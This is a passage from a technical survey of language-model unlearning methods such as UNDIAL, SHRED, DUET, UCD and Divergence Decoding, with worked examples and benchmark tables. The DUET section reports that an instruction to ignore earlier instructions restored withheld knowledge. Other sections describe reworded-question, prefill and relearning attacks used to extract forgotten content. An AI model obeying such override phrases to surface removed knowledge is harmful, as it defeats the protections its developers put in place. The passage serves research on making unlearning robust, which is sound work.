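The result changes when the forget set is an entire class, such as all images of ships. The starting model learned from those images what ships look like, so it still recognises held-out ships, and its predictions on them pass that knowledge to the new model. Mirlach and colleagues found that a model retrained without the class was the better teacher in this case.

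### Clues that the substitution misses

The ship example points to a limit that ReGUn shares with the methods for text. They all get their targets from a model that still has the unwanted knowledge, and rely on the substitute input not to bring it out. Any clue left in the substitute can therefore carry that knowledge into the target, and from there into the new model.

A passage in which Jon plays Skyball at the Mystic Academy is still easy to recognise as Harry Potter, and if the starting model recognises it, its supposedly generic prediction comes from the books. Similarly, changing Wattenbach's name in a biography leaves his dates, employers and colleagues in place, and Liu and colleagues' added instruction to write about someone else doesn't remove them. Their causal account also assumes that the person's name comes before the facts, so it fails for a sentence such as "Germany is the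 birth country of Wattenbach", where the model has to predict the name of the person to be forgotten. They suggest rewriting such text in the style of Wikipedia, where the name usually comes first.

Removing every clue would also be a mistake, because a retrained model can still make sensible guesses. For example, anyone could guess from the title that *Shale Stories*, an invented book in TOFU, has something to do with shale. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a title of similar meaning, *Slate Tales*, so that the target would keep only what the title gives away. They used GPT-4 to write the substitute titles, but someone still has to decide which clues are fair to keep for each kind of material.

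Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a substitute in *Erasing Without Remembering*. Their method, PerMU, adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of the subject's name, which they found affects the answer more than any other part of the question. The starting model then tends to predict words that fit the grammar instead of the fact. PerMU also subtracts the model's ordinary prediction from this noisy one, which further lowers the true answer's score if that answer is still likely despite the noise. The new model is trained to match the result.

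Wang and colleagues designed PerMU after testing 13 earlier methods on rephrased questions, reversed relations and questions that require one further step of reasoning. The unlearned models could often still recall paraphrased versions of the forgotten answers. They report that PerMU improved forgetting by up to 50% and how well the forgetting extended to such related questions by up to 44%. However, the subtraction may also lower the probability of words that any model would guess from the rest of the sentence, because these words also have a high probability in the ordinary prediction.

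## Targets from edited or instructed predictions of the same model

Name and image substitution change the starting model's input. One can instead keep the original text and either edit the model's prediction or put an instruction before the text. The model then acts as its own teacher, and nobody has to find suitable substitutes.

### Three ways to edit a prediction

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) runs the frozen starting model on the forget text and subtracts a set amount, γ, from the logit of the token that actually comes next. It converts the edited logits into probabilities, which are the target for that position, and minimises the KL divergence between this target and the prediction of the model being trained. Subtracting γ divides the token's odds by e^γ, which is about 20 for γ = 3 and 22,000 for γ = 10.

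A fixed γ has less effect on tokens that the model predicts with high probability. A token with a probability of 0.99, about the average for forget answers in TOFU's starting model, still has a probability of 0.83 after 3 is subtracted from its logit. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the forget token's target probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and scaling up the others in proportion. It also computes the target from the current model at every step instead of from the starting model.

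*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) edits the starting model's predictions at only some positions. It ranks the tokens in each forget text by the probability the starting model gives them and selects the least likely, usually half. Names, dates and other details tend to fall in this half, and grammar in the other. At the selected positions, SHRED sets the forget token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A second version, meant for paraphrases, also removes the most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability. At all other positions, the target is the starting model's unedited prediction, which takes the place of a retain set.

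Suppose four tokens can follow "The author was born in", and the starting model gives Karachi, Pakistan, Lima and Oslo logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Karachi is the token to forget. These are the first targets under each method.

| Token | Starting model | UNDIAL, γ = 3 | UNDIAL, γ = 10 | Unilogit | SHRED, one token | SHRED, likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.831 | 0.197 | 0.0002 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
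| Pakistan | 0.112 | 0.534 | 0.665 | 0.499 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Lima | 0.041 | 0.197 | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Oslo | 0.015 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

With a real vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Unilogit would give Karachi a probability of 0.00003, so its first target would nearly match that of SHRED's one-token version. SHRED edits the prediction for Karachi only if the token's probability ranks in the lower half of its text. Otherwise the target keeps Karachi at 0.831 and training preserves the fact. SHRED is probably weaker on names that take several tokens, because the model gives "achi" a probability near 1 after "Kar", and SHRED will usually leave that second token unedited.

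SHRED's selection is the reverse of the weighting in WGA and CALIBURN. It agrees better with Yang and colleagues' finding that important tokens tend to have low probability.

The loss printed in the SHRED paper can't be quite what Hu and colleagues ran. It compares the model with the target only on the tokens left after the removal. The two agree exactly on those tokens at the first step, so the loss would be zero and training would not change the model. The code presumably keeps the removed token in the comparison.

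### Where the probability goes

In every target except the last, Pakistan becomes the most likely token. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives the general rule. If a forget token's probability falls from p to zero and the other tokens keep their ratios, a runner-up's probability rises from s to s/(1 − p), which is 0.665 here. The model no longer predicts the city but gives the country much more probability. A synonym of the forgotten word can become the most likely token in the same way.

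NPO has this problem too. *ReLearn* (2025) shows a case in which NPO moved the original model's second-ranked token into first place, and warns that such a token may be just as sensitive as the one it replaces. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* found that NPO's outputs stayed closer in meaning to the forgotten answers than the retrained model's did.

A fixed target at least limits the shift. Each step of gradient ascent raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the runner-up's lead over the rest grows. If training could move the four logits in the example independently, gradient ascent would raise Pakistan to about 0.95 by the time Karachi had fallen to 0.01, whereas UNDIAL would stop Pakistan at 0.665. NPO's weight changes how fast gradient ascent shifts the probability but not where it goes.

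SHRED's second version also removes Pakistan, but it can't distinguish related facts from sensible guesses. Where grammar allows only a few words, it removes those too and trains the model towards unlikely ones.

### Fixed and refreshed targets

UNDIAL's target also becomes outdated as unlearning proceeds. Throughout the run, it keeps the starting model's predictions for all the other tokens, and the forget set has influenced those predictions. Vasilev and colleagues argue that if unlearning brings the current model closer to the retrained one, the current model's predictions are a better basis for the target.

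On 100 forget examples from the news half of MUSE, the KL divergence between Unilogit's targets and the retrained model's predictions fell during training and ended well below the divergence for the starting model's unedited predictions. UNDIAL's targets were never closer to the retrained model's predictions than those unedited predictions were. One likely reason is that UNDIAL lowers the probability of every token in the forget text, including ordinary words that a retrained model would also predict.

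Unilogit does this as well, and its target for the forget token is always 1/|V|, so the improvement must come from the other tokens. Yet the forget loss contains no information about them. The target copies the current model's ratios between them, whatever those are, so the loss depends only on the forget token's own probability, p. Vasilev and colleagues use reverse KL divergence, which measures the current model's distribution from the target instead of the other way round. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

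$$W_{Unilogit}=p\,\log\frac{p\,(|V|-1)}{1-p}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, the logarithm falls only from 12.6 to 5.8 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Unilogit's forget loss is therefore close to WGA with α = 1, except that it stops pushing the forget token down when the token's probability reaches 1/|V|. The other tokens' probabilities change only through the weights they share with the forget token and through the KL penalty on retain data. The target became more accurate because the model did, and it gave the model no extra guidance about what to say instead. Unilogit also removes the limit that a fixed target places on the runner-up's probability. In the four-token example, a target fixed at the start would stop Pakistan at 0.50. With a refreshed target, and the logits again free to move independently, Pakistan would reach about 0.63 by the time Karachi had fallen to 0.25.

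Refreshing the target nevertheless helped in the one direct test. Vasilev and colleagues compared Unilogit with a version that built its targets from the starting model, and found that Unilogit forgot more when both were tuned to keep the same amount of knowledge from the retain set on MUSE's news articles. The version with starting-model targets still did better than UNDIAL, so setting a probability also worked better than subtracting a constant.

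The differences are small compared with the remaining distance from the retrained model. The first three methods in this table use a KL penalty on retain data, while SHRED uses no retain data.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage (near 0 is best) | Knowledge, retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.6 | 63.3 | −99.8 | 55.0 |
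| Retrained model | 20.3 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | −93.8 | 50.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | −99.8 | 48.6 |
| Unilogit | 39.5 | 54.3 | −99.8 | 52.0 |
| SHRED | 20.2 | not reported | −12.2 | 38.9 |

Unilogit has the best balance of the first three, but its knowledge of the forget set is still 20 points above the retrained model's, and the privacy attack detects the forgotten articles as easily as before unlearning. SHRED's results come from a separate set of runs. It matches the retrained model on verbatim recall and comes much closer to it on privacy, but loses over a quarter of its knowledge of the retain set. Hu and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting forgetting as a real success if the model keeps at least 60% of the retrained model's utility.

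Their main test of the edit itself, on TOFU, varied the share of positions selected. With 10%, the model forgot little. With 100%, which they consider essentially UNDIAL, it forgot the most but also lost the most utility, and the trade-off was worse than with smaller shares. Selecting 50% to 75% gave the best results. Dong and colleagues had already found something similar with a variant of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and named entities.

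TOFU's utility score understates what the model loses under SHRED. The score rose to 0.66, above the retrained model's 0.61, although the probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. It rose because the model got better at answering questions about real authors and general facts, an ability that fine-tuning on fictitious authors had suppressed.

SHRED resisted relearning better than NPO and RMU. After 200 steps of training on 40 of the 400 forget examples, the probability of the correct forget answers rose by 0.15 with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. The same training raised it by 0.05 in the retrained model, which had no forgotten answers to recover.

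SHRED can remove only what the forget text contains. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, accuracy fell by just 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues searched the forget documents for distinctive words from the correct answers and found a match for 46% of the questions. When they read five of the matched documents, only one contained information related to its question.

### A definite stopping point

The main advantage of an edited target over NPO is that the loss has a minimum at a known prediction. With UNDIAL, the gradient is zero once the model's prediction matches the target.

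Dong and colleagues tested this on 15,000 memorised passages, using the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Extraction likelihood measures how often the model's continuations reproduce three-token sequences from a passage. MAUVE measures how closely the model's text resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Extraction likelihood (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
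| Starting model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

After one epoch, NPO is as good as UNDIAL with γ = 3, but a second epoch ruins the model's writing. Raising UNDIAL's γ from 10 to 30 changes very little, because the target probability for the forget token is already close to zero at 10. Stronger forgetting with UNDIAL still lowers text quality considerably on this small model. The loss was much smaller on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, where γ = 10 cut extraction likelihood from 0.344 to 0.070 and MAUVE only from 0.781 to 0.736.

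Dong and colleagues also ran several removal requests in a row on MUSE. UNDIAL kept utility above 0.4 throughout, while the utility of the other methods fell close to zero.

The minimum applies only to the text used in training, though. When Vasilev and colleagues ran UNDIAL on MUSE's news articles with γ = 4 and a KL penalty, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cut verbatim recall from 41.5 to 21.2. It also cut retain knowledge from 53.0 to 26.5, although the edit and the minimum were unchanged. A higher learning rate also reduced neighbouring knowledge when they used Unilogit to train Llama 3.1 8B on RWKU without retain data. At a learning rate of 0.0000002, Unilogit's forget score was 20.4 and its score on neighbouring knowledge was 65.7, slightly better overall than NPO's 19.3 and 60.0. At 0.0000005, Unilogit's scores fell to 5.8 and 43.2.

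SHRED's runs suggest that the unedited positions account for much of its stability. When SHRED left some positions unedited, utility on TOFU settled and then stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of steps. It drifted further when SHRED edited every position. Both versions have a fixed target, but only the version with unedited positions also trains the model to keep some of its original predictions.

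A known stopping point isn't necessarily the right one, because the amount subtracted, the value 1/|V| and SHRED's zero are all chosen without reference to a retrained model. A company can leave UNDIAL or SHRED running with less risk of collapse than NPO, but it still can't tell from the loss whether the model has forgotten too much or too little.

### Instructing the teacher

Language models can also follow an instruction to withhold what they know. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) told Llama 3.2 3B that it was supposed to have unlearned the Harry Potter series and should answer as if it had never known the books. Its score on 500 questions about them, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 40.0 to 4.5 without any training. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.6.

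DUET trains the instructed behaviour into the model's weights:

1. The frozen starting model reads the instruction and a question, and gives its logits for the first token of the answer.
2. The model being trained, or student, reads only the question and gives its own logits for that token.
3. The loss penalises the differences between the two on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits.

Training used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects, with the same loss and instruction for both. It needs neither the forgotten answers nor written refusals.

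The student scored 6.0 on the 500 questions, and the instruction to ignore earlier instructions raised this only to 7.3. Its score on other questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3, while its MMLU score stayed at 61.5%. UNDIAL forgot much less on the same test, scoring 29.1 on questions about the books and 73.9 on other questions. DUET worked less well on other models, lowering the score on questions about the books from 31.9 to 16.7 on Qwen2.5 3B and from 50.4 to 24.6 on Mistral 7B.

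Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 refine the instruction, and then compared it with simpler ones.

| Instruction to the teacher | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | Other questions (higher is better) | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Refined instruction | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Don't answer questions about Harry Potter | 10.1 | 82.0 | 60.7 |
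| Don't answer any question | 25.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Shorten your answer | 27.6 | 83.5 | 61.5 |

Unlike CALIBURN's experiments, this one varies only the teacher. A worse instruction clearly gives a worse student. The last row also gives reason to doubt the measure, since an instruction unrelated to Harry Potter still lowered the score by 12 points, probably partly because it changed how the model phrases its answers.

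Other kinds of bad teacher also gave poor results. With a model unlearned by gradient ascent as the teacher, the student scored 19.5 on the books and only 42.9 on other questions. Averaging the logits of three teachers with differently worded refusal instructions gave 9.8 on the books, worse than the 4.9 from the single teacher in that set of runs. Liu and colleagues had got better results with twenty substitute names than with one, but their aim was to average out arbitrary facts, whereas the teachers here differed in how they began a refusal.

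Zhong and colleagues credit DUET's success to the detail in the teacher's logits, because ordinary training on refusals barely reduced the score, to 37.8. Their own tests only partly support this, because the detail helped protect other knowledge but wasn't needed for forgetting. A student that matched only the teacher's highest logit scored just 5.7 on the books, but it scored 63.2 on other questions, compared with 76.3 when it matched 1,000 logits.

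DUET also has a definite target, but its result still depends on the learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.000003 to 0.000007 lowered the score on the books from 6.1 to 2.8 and the score on other questions from 76.3 to 52.8. The instructed teacher scored 80.1 on those other questions, so the student had moved away from its teacher on them while learning to match it on the training questions.

The instruction also determines what the student forgets. For cybersecurity, Zhong and colleagues told the teacher to refuse every question about computer security, harmless or not. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 43.7% to 26.6% with no loss on MMLU, but MMLU covers so many subjects that losing one would barely change the score.

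The training covers only the first token of the answer, so it may leave the rest intact. When Zhong and colleagues reworded the Harry Potter questions as academic or fan-fiction requests, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time against this method, compared with 40% against gradient ascent and 44% against SimNPO.

### One instruction for each goal

A company may want a model to forget the Harry Potter books, still discuss related works such as *Fantastic Beasts*, and resist an attacker who writes the first words of its answer for it. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gives the frozen teacher a separate instruction for each goal. The method rewrites all the training data as questions and answers and adds contrasting examples near the boundary of the forget set. The loss trains the student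 to match the teacher's highest logits, as in DUET, and also pulls the student's highest logits towards the teacher's values. The second term applies to any forbidden answer that the student still favours but the teacher no longer ranks highly.

They compared this with a teacher that received all the instructions at once.

| Model | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | Related works, % correct (higher is better) | Attacks that succeed, % (lower is better) | MMLU, % |
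|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Teacher with all instructions | 6.2 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 60.3 |
| DUET, trained on that teacher | 3.2 | 26.8 | 39.5 | 49.9 |
| Teacher with the right instruction each time | 2.1 | 58.5 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
| Multi-goal method | 2.7 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 59.2 |

The teacher with all the instructions refused too many questions about related works, and the DUET student ended up with the same low score. With a separate instruction for each goal, both teacher and student kept their knowledge of related works. The new loss contributed little. When Zhong, Liu and Zhu restored DUET's loss but kept the separate instructions and new data, the student scored 3.2 on the books and 57.6% on related works, and attacks still succeeded 12.5% of the time. The instructions and the data changed together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

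A student can do worse or better than its teacher. The DUET student in the table was much easier to attack than its teacher. But on a cybersecurity version of the test, the teacher with all the instructions answered 86.0% of questions about neighbouring subjects correctly, and its DUET student answered 95.3%.

Several newer methods extend the training to whole answers that the student generates, with an instructed teacher scoring each token. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) first looks for a teacher that gives strong guidance throughout the student's answers, then freezes it. *CUSE* (2026), which is for models that take images as well as text, uses one instruction for forgetting and another for retaining.

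Training on whole answers has a problem that training on the first token avoids. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that if the student has already written part of the forgotten answer, the teacher tends to complete it despite the instruction. Training the student to copy the teacher would then restore the fact. The method therefore edits the instructed teacher's prediction, masking the forgotten answer before the student learns from it.

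## Small auxiliary models as the reference

A teacher model that still has the unwanted knowledge can leak some of it through its predictions. Training a small model without the forget set avoids this and takes far less compute than retraining the large one. But a large model trained to match the small one would lose abilities that the small one never had. Several methods therefore use small models only to estimate the difference between the starting model and the retrained model, then apply that difference to the starting model's logits. Most of them do this at each token during generation, without changing the starting model's weights.

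### ULD: subtracting what an assistant has memorised

In 2024, Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, trained a small assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. It learns the forget documents by ordinary training, and on retain documents it learns to give every token the same probability. Their method, ULD (unlearning from logit difference), then computes

$$\ell_{ULD}=\ell_{start}-\alpha\,\ell_{assistant}$$

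where each ℓ is a model's list of next-token logits and α sets the strength. On unrelated text, the assistant's logits are all equal, so subtracting them changes no probabilities. On forget text, the subtraction lowers the tokens that the assistant has memorised. The assistant's training loss has a floor, so it can't run away as gradient ascent does.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ULD builds the assistant from the first 8 of the model's 32 layers and trains only LoRA matrices with about 20 million weights. On the 10% TOFU task, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for NPO with retain training. ULD kept the starting model's utility of 0.62, while NPO's fell to 0.53. However, ULD did some damage that the utility score doesn't show, as word overlap with the correct answers to retain questions fell from 98.2 to 85.9.

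The result depends heavily on what the assistant has learned. Ji and colleagues trained it to memorise paraphrases of the forget answers and to stay neutral on altered versions with wrong facts. Without either kind of extra data, forget quality fell to 10⁻⁷. With the paraphrases alone, it was 0.51, but utility was only 0.55. Forget quality is based on paraphrased answers, so an assistant that has learned only the original wording probably does little to improve it. The same extra data made NPO with a KL penalty worse, so the data alone does not explain ULD's success.

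The assistant also memorises the grammar of the forget documents. After "The author was born", it gives "in" a probability close to 1, so ULD lowers the probability of "in" as well as that of the city name that follows. A retrained model would predict "in" just as confidently.

### UCD: the difference between two small models

A second small model can supply the missing comparison. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, start from a small base model that has not seen the forget set. They fine-tune one copy on the forget set, here called A_forget, and another on the retain set, A_retain. UCD (unlearning via contrastive decoding) sets

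$$\log P_{UCD}(y\mid x)=\log P_{start}(y\mid x)-\alpha\left[\log A_{forget}(y\mid x)-\log A_{retain}(y\mid x)\right]$$

for each possible next token y after the text x, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Both small models expect "in" after "born", so UCD hardly changes it. Only the model trained on the forget set favours Karachi, so that token loses probability.

UCD recovers the retrained model exactly if the small models differ from each other in the same way as the large ones do. Suppose that for every token and every text

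$$\log A_{forget}-\log A_{retain}=m\left(\log P_{start}-\log P_{retrained}\right)$$

with the same constant m. Substituting this into UCD's formula gives log P_start − αm(log P_start − log P_retrained). With α = 1/m, the two copies of log P_start cancel and only log P_retrained remains.

In the three-city example, the starting model's logits for Karachi, Lima and Oslo are 2, 1 and 0, and the retrained model's are all equal, so the large models' logits differ by 2, 1 and 0. If m is 0.5, the small models' logits differ by 1, 0.5 and 0, and UCD gives these probabilities.

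| α | Karachi | Lima | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |

Subtraction removes too little at α = 1 and too much at α = 3, but nobody can calculate m without the retrained model. The small models may also have learned the wrong pattern. If their logits differed by 1, 0 and 0, then α = 2 would give Lima 0.576 and the other two cities 0.212 each, and no value of α would make all three equal.

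### UCD on the benchmarks

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied UCD to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the auxiliaries. Each auxiliary is smaller than the main model, but the two together have more parameters than it does. The table shows the results on MUSE's news articles.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage (near 0 is best) | Knowledge, retain set (higher is better) |
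|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| UCD, α = 0.01 (almost the starting model) | 57.0 | 44.3 | −100.0 | 42.6 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | −99.9 | 45.7 |
| UCD, α = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| UCD, NPO model in place of A_retain | 1.4 | 25.5 | 63.9 | 28.1 |
| Clipped UCD, NPO model in place of A_retain | 3.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 | 39.3 |

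With α = 1, UCD comes within 2.3 points of the retrained model on every measure except privacy, where its score of 9.6 falls just outside the passing range of −5 to 5. Privacy is also the measure most sensitive to α, with a score of −99.9 at α = 0.5. The researchers tried four values of α and reported the best.

UCD could not be run on the Harry Potter half of MUSE because no clean model was available. Any Llama 2 base model is clean with respect to the news articles in the other half, which appeared after its training data ended. But Llama 2 was trained on the Harry Potter books, so a clean version would have to be pre-trained from scratch. UCD is therefore easiest to use when the unwanted material was added in a separate, later stage of training, as in most benchmarks. Eldan and Russinovich needed no clean model because they compared the starting model with a copy trained further on the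 books.

When no clean model exists, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using a model already unlearned by another method. They write that this improves the trade-off, but on the news articles the scores for retained knowledge fell from 34.3 to 28.1, while verbatim recall and privacy hardly changed. Knowledge of the forget set, already lower than the retrained model's, fell further, because excessive forgetting in the reference carries over to the new model. The clipped version, which only lowers logits, did better, coming closer to the retrained model than NPO did on all four measures, but it still failed the privacy test badly.

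On the 5% TOFU task, again with the 13-billion-parameter model, UCD passed the forget-quality test and had higher utility than the retrained model. On the 10% task with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13-billion-parameter auxiliaries, UCD's utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the higher utility to contrastive decoding, which other work had found to improve text quality.

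A simpler explanation is that the retain-trained auxiliary has learned the retain answers and the forget-trained one hasn't, so UCD raises those answers' probabilities. The large model also had room to improve. On the 10% task, the 13-billion-parameter baseline, apparently the retrained model, had a word overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers to retain questions, hardly better than its 0.40 on forget questions it was not trained on. UCD scored 0.54 on the retain questions. Higher utility than the retrained model's may therefore mean that UCD added knowledge rather than preserving it.

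UCD needs less hardware for training but more for generating text. For the 70-billion-parameter model, two 48-gigabyte GPUs were enough to train the auxiliaries, while NPO ran out of memory on eight 141-gigabyte GPUs. But generating text with UCD took four of the larger GPUs instead of one.

### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same formula as UCD with much smaller auxiliaries. They also changed the auxiliaries' training data on TOFU, where the retain set is nine times the size of the forget set. Two models trained on one set each would differ partly because one had much more training data, so Merchant and Levy trained one small model on both sets and the other on the retain set alone. These models differ for the same reason as the starting and retrained models, which is that only one of them trained on the forget set. This makes it more plausible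 that the two differences are proportional.

A second version ranks tokens by how much higher the model trained on both sets scores them than the model trained on the retain set alone does, then blocks the top k tokens or lowers their logits.

The table shows results on the 10% TOFU task for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 auxiliaries. The scores follow *OpenUnlearning*, and utility is measured relative to that of the starting model. A higher memorisation score means less memorisation.

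| Model | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Linear version, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank version, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Distilled linear version | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
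| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The linear version almost matches the retrained model on every score. The rank version has a higher overall score only because it shows much less memorisation than the retrained model, which the overall score rewards but the privacy score penalises. ULD lost more than half its utility, which contrasts sharply with the results of Ji and colleagues. Unlike the original TOFU score, this utility score also penalises incoherent answers to forget questions, and the settings may also have differed.

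The best values of α fit the proportionality result well. With 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the privacy score was 0.53 at α = 1, peaked at 0.96 around α = 1.4 and fell to 0.73 at α = 2. With 3-billion-parameter auxiliaries, it peaked at α = 1.2. If the differences are roughly proportional, m is about 0.7 for the smaller pair and 0.8 for the larger, so both pairs underestimate the change, the smaller pair by more. Once α had been adjusted, the size of the auxiliaries made little difference on TOFU, where the best overall scores were 0.78 and 0.79.

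Similarity between the auxiliary and the target model mattered more. Merchant and Levy also built auxiliaries from OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models, which split text into different tokens than Llama does, and mapped those tokens onto Llama's. They describe the results as close to those of the Llama auxiliaries, but the overall scores on TOFU were between 0.44 and 0.59, below NPO's. Some of the loss may come from the mapping. Trigram models, which predict a word from the two before it, failed almost completely on TOFU but did well on some of the MUSE tests, mostly those whose questions closely resembled the training text.

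On MUSE's news articles, Divergence Decoding was slightly better than the strongest earlier methods at removing knowledge but worse at preventing verbatim recall. Simple filters do well at preventing verbatim recall because they only have to recognise a passage.

The knowledge remains in the large model's weights, and anyone who controls the system can switch off the auxiliary models. Merchant and Levy therefore also distilled the linear version into a single model. They trained the starting model on the forget set to match the combined prediction of the three frozen models, with a KL divergence as the only loss. On a test that samples many answers to each question, the distilled model leaked about as much as the retrained model.

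Distillation also saves computation in the long run. Two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries add about 25% to the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model. By the paper's formula, distilling over ten passes through the forget set takes less total computation than keeping the auxiliaries once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as that set contains. A company that needs only a few test runs would do better to keep the auxiliaries.

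### How proxy quality limits the result

The proportionality result requires perfect small models. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, proved what can be said about imperfect ones. They worked with classifiers, which choose a label y for an input x, and call the auxiliary models proxies. The initial proxy, p̂, approximates the distribution of labels in all the original data. The retain proxy, p̂_r, approximates the ideal, p_r, which is the true distribution in the retained data. With f as the starting model and η as the scale, the unlearned model is

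$$\log q_\eta(y\mid x)=\log f(y\mid x)+\eta\,\log\frac{\hat p_r(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}-Z_x(\eta)$$

where Z_x(η) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. UCD has this form, with its α as η. So does ULD, with a retain proxy that gives every token the same probability.

To find the remaining distance from the ideal, subtract log q_η from log p_r, average over the ideal's labels and then average over inputs. Writing D for the average KL divergence, the result is an exact identity:

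$$D(p_r\,\|\,q_\eta)=D(p_r\,\|\,f)+Z(\eta)+\eta\left[D(p_r\,\|\,\hat p_r)-D(p_r\,\|\,\hat p)\right]$$

D(p_r‖f) is the starting model's distance from the ideal. Z(η) is the average of the normalising constants. The bracket compares the proxies and is negative if the retain proxy models the ideal better than the initial proxy does. If neither the bracket nor Z(η) is positive, unlearning cannot increase the average distance.

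Z(η) starts at zero and its graph curves upward. If the starting model resembles the initial proxy more than the retain proxy, Z(η) first falls below zero and then rises back above it. Dine and Furon call the value of η where Z(η) returns to zero η_max, the largest safe scale. A simple search can find it using only the models' outputs, without a retrained model.

The three-city example, with m = 0.5 and a perfect retain proxy, gives these values.

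| η | Starting distance | Z(η) | η × proxy comparison | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.146 | −0.082 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.309 | −0.146 | −0.163 | 0.000 |
| 2.9 | 0.309 | −0.006 | −0.237 | 0.066 |

In this example, a scale of 2 would match the ideal exactly, but the largest safe scale is just above 2.9, because "safe" means only that the model ends up no further from the ideal than it began. A scale at that limit would make Karachi less likely than Oslo.

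### The check and the errors that cancel

The guarantee depends on the retain proxy modeling the ideal distribution better than the initial proxy does. Part of this condition can be tested on held-out retained data, where the true labels come from the ideal distribution, by comparing the average log-probability each proxy gives those labels. If the initial proxy's average is higher, the algorithm sets the scale to zero and leaves the model unchanged. It does the same if Z(η) rises from the start.

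Nobody knows what the ideal would predict on the forget data, so this part of the condition remains untested. Dine and Furon argue that this part has little weight because the forget set is usually a small share of the data. It does have little weight in the average, but the forget set is where the model has to change. If the forget set makes up 1% of the inputs, a method could satisfy the guarantee while moving away from the ideal on most of that 1%.

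A second result does not require the retain proxy to be better. For scales up to η_max, the remaining distance is at most

$$(1-\eta)\,D(p_r\,\|\,f)+\eta\left[D(p_r\,\|\,\hat p_r)-D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\right]+\eta\left[D(p\,\|\,f)+R\right]$$

where p is the true distribution of the original data and R is a remainder that shrinks with the forget set's share. Each proxy's error appears here, but one is subtracted from the other, so two equally inaccurate proxies can still give a small bound.

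The unlearning formula uses only the difference between the two proxies' logits, so an error they share cancels out. If both proxies in the three-city example make Oslo's logit 1 too high, their logits are 1, 0.5 and 1 for the initial proxy and 0, 0 and 1 for the retain proxy. The difference is still 1, 0.5 and 0, so the unlearned model is the same as before. This is a reason to build both proxies in the same way, as Merchant and Levy did on TOFU, rather than improve the retain proxy alone.

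### Experiments with better and worse proxies

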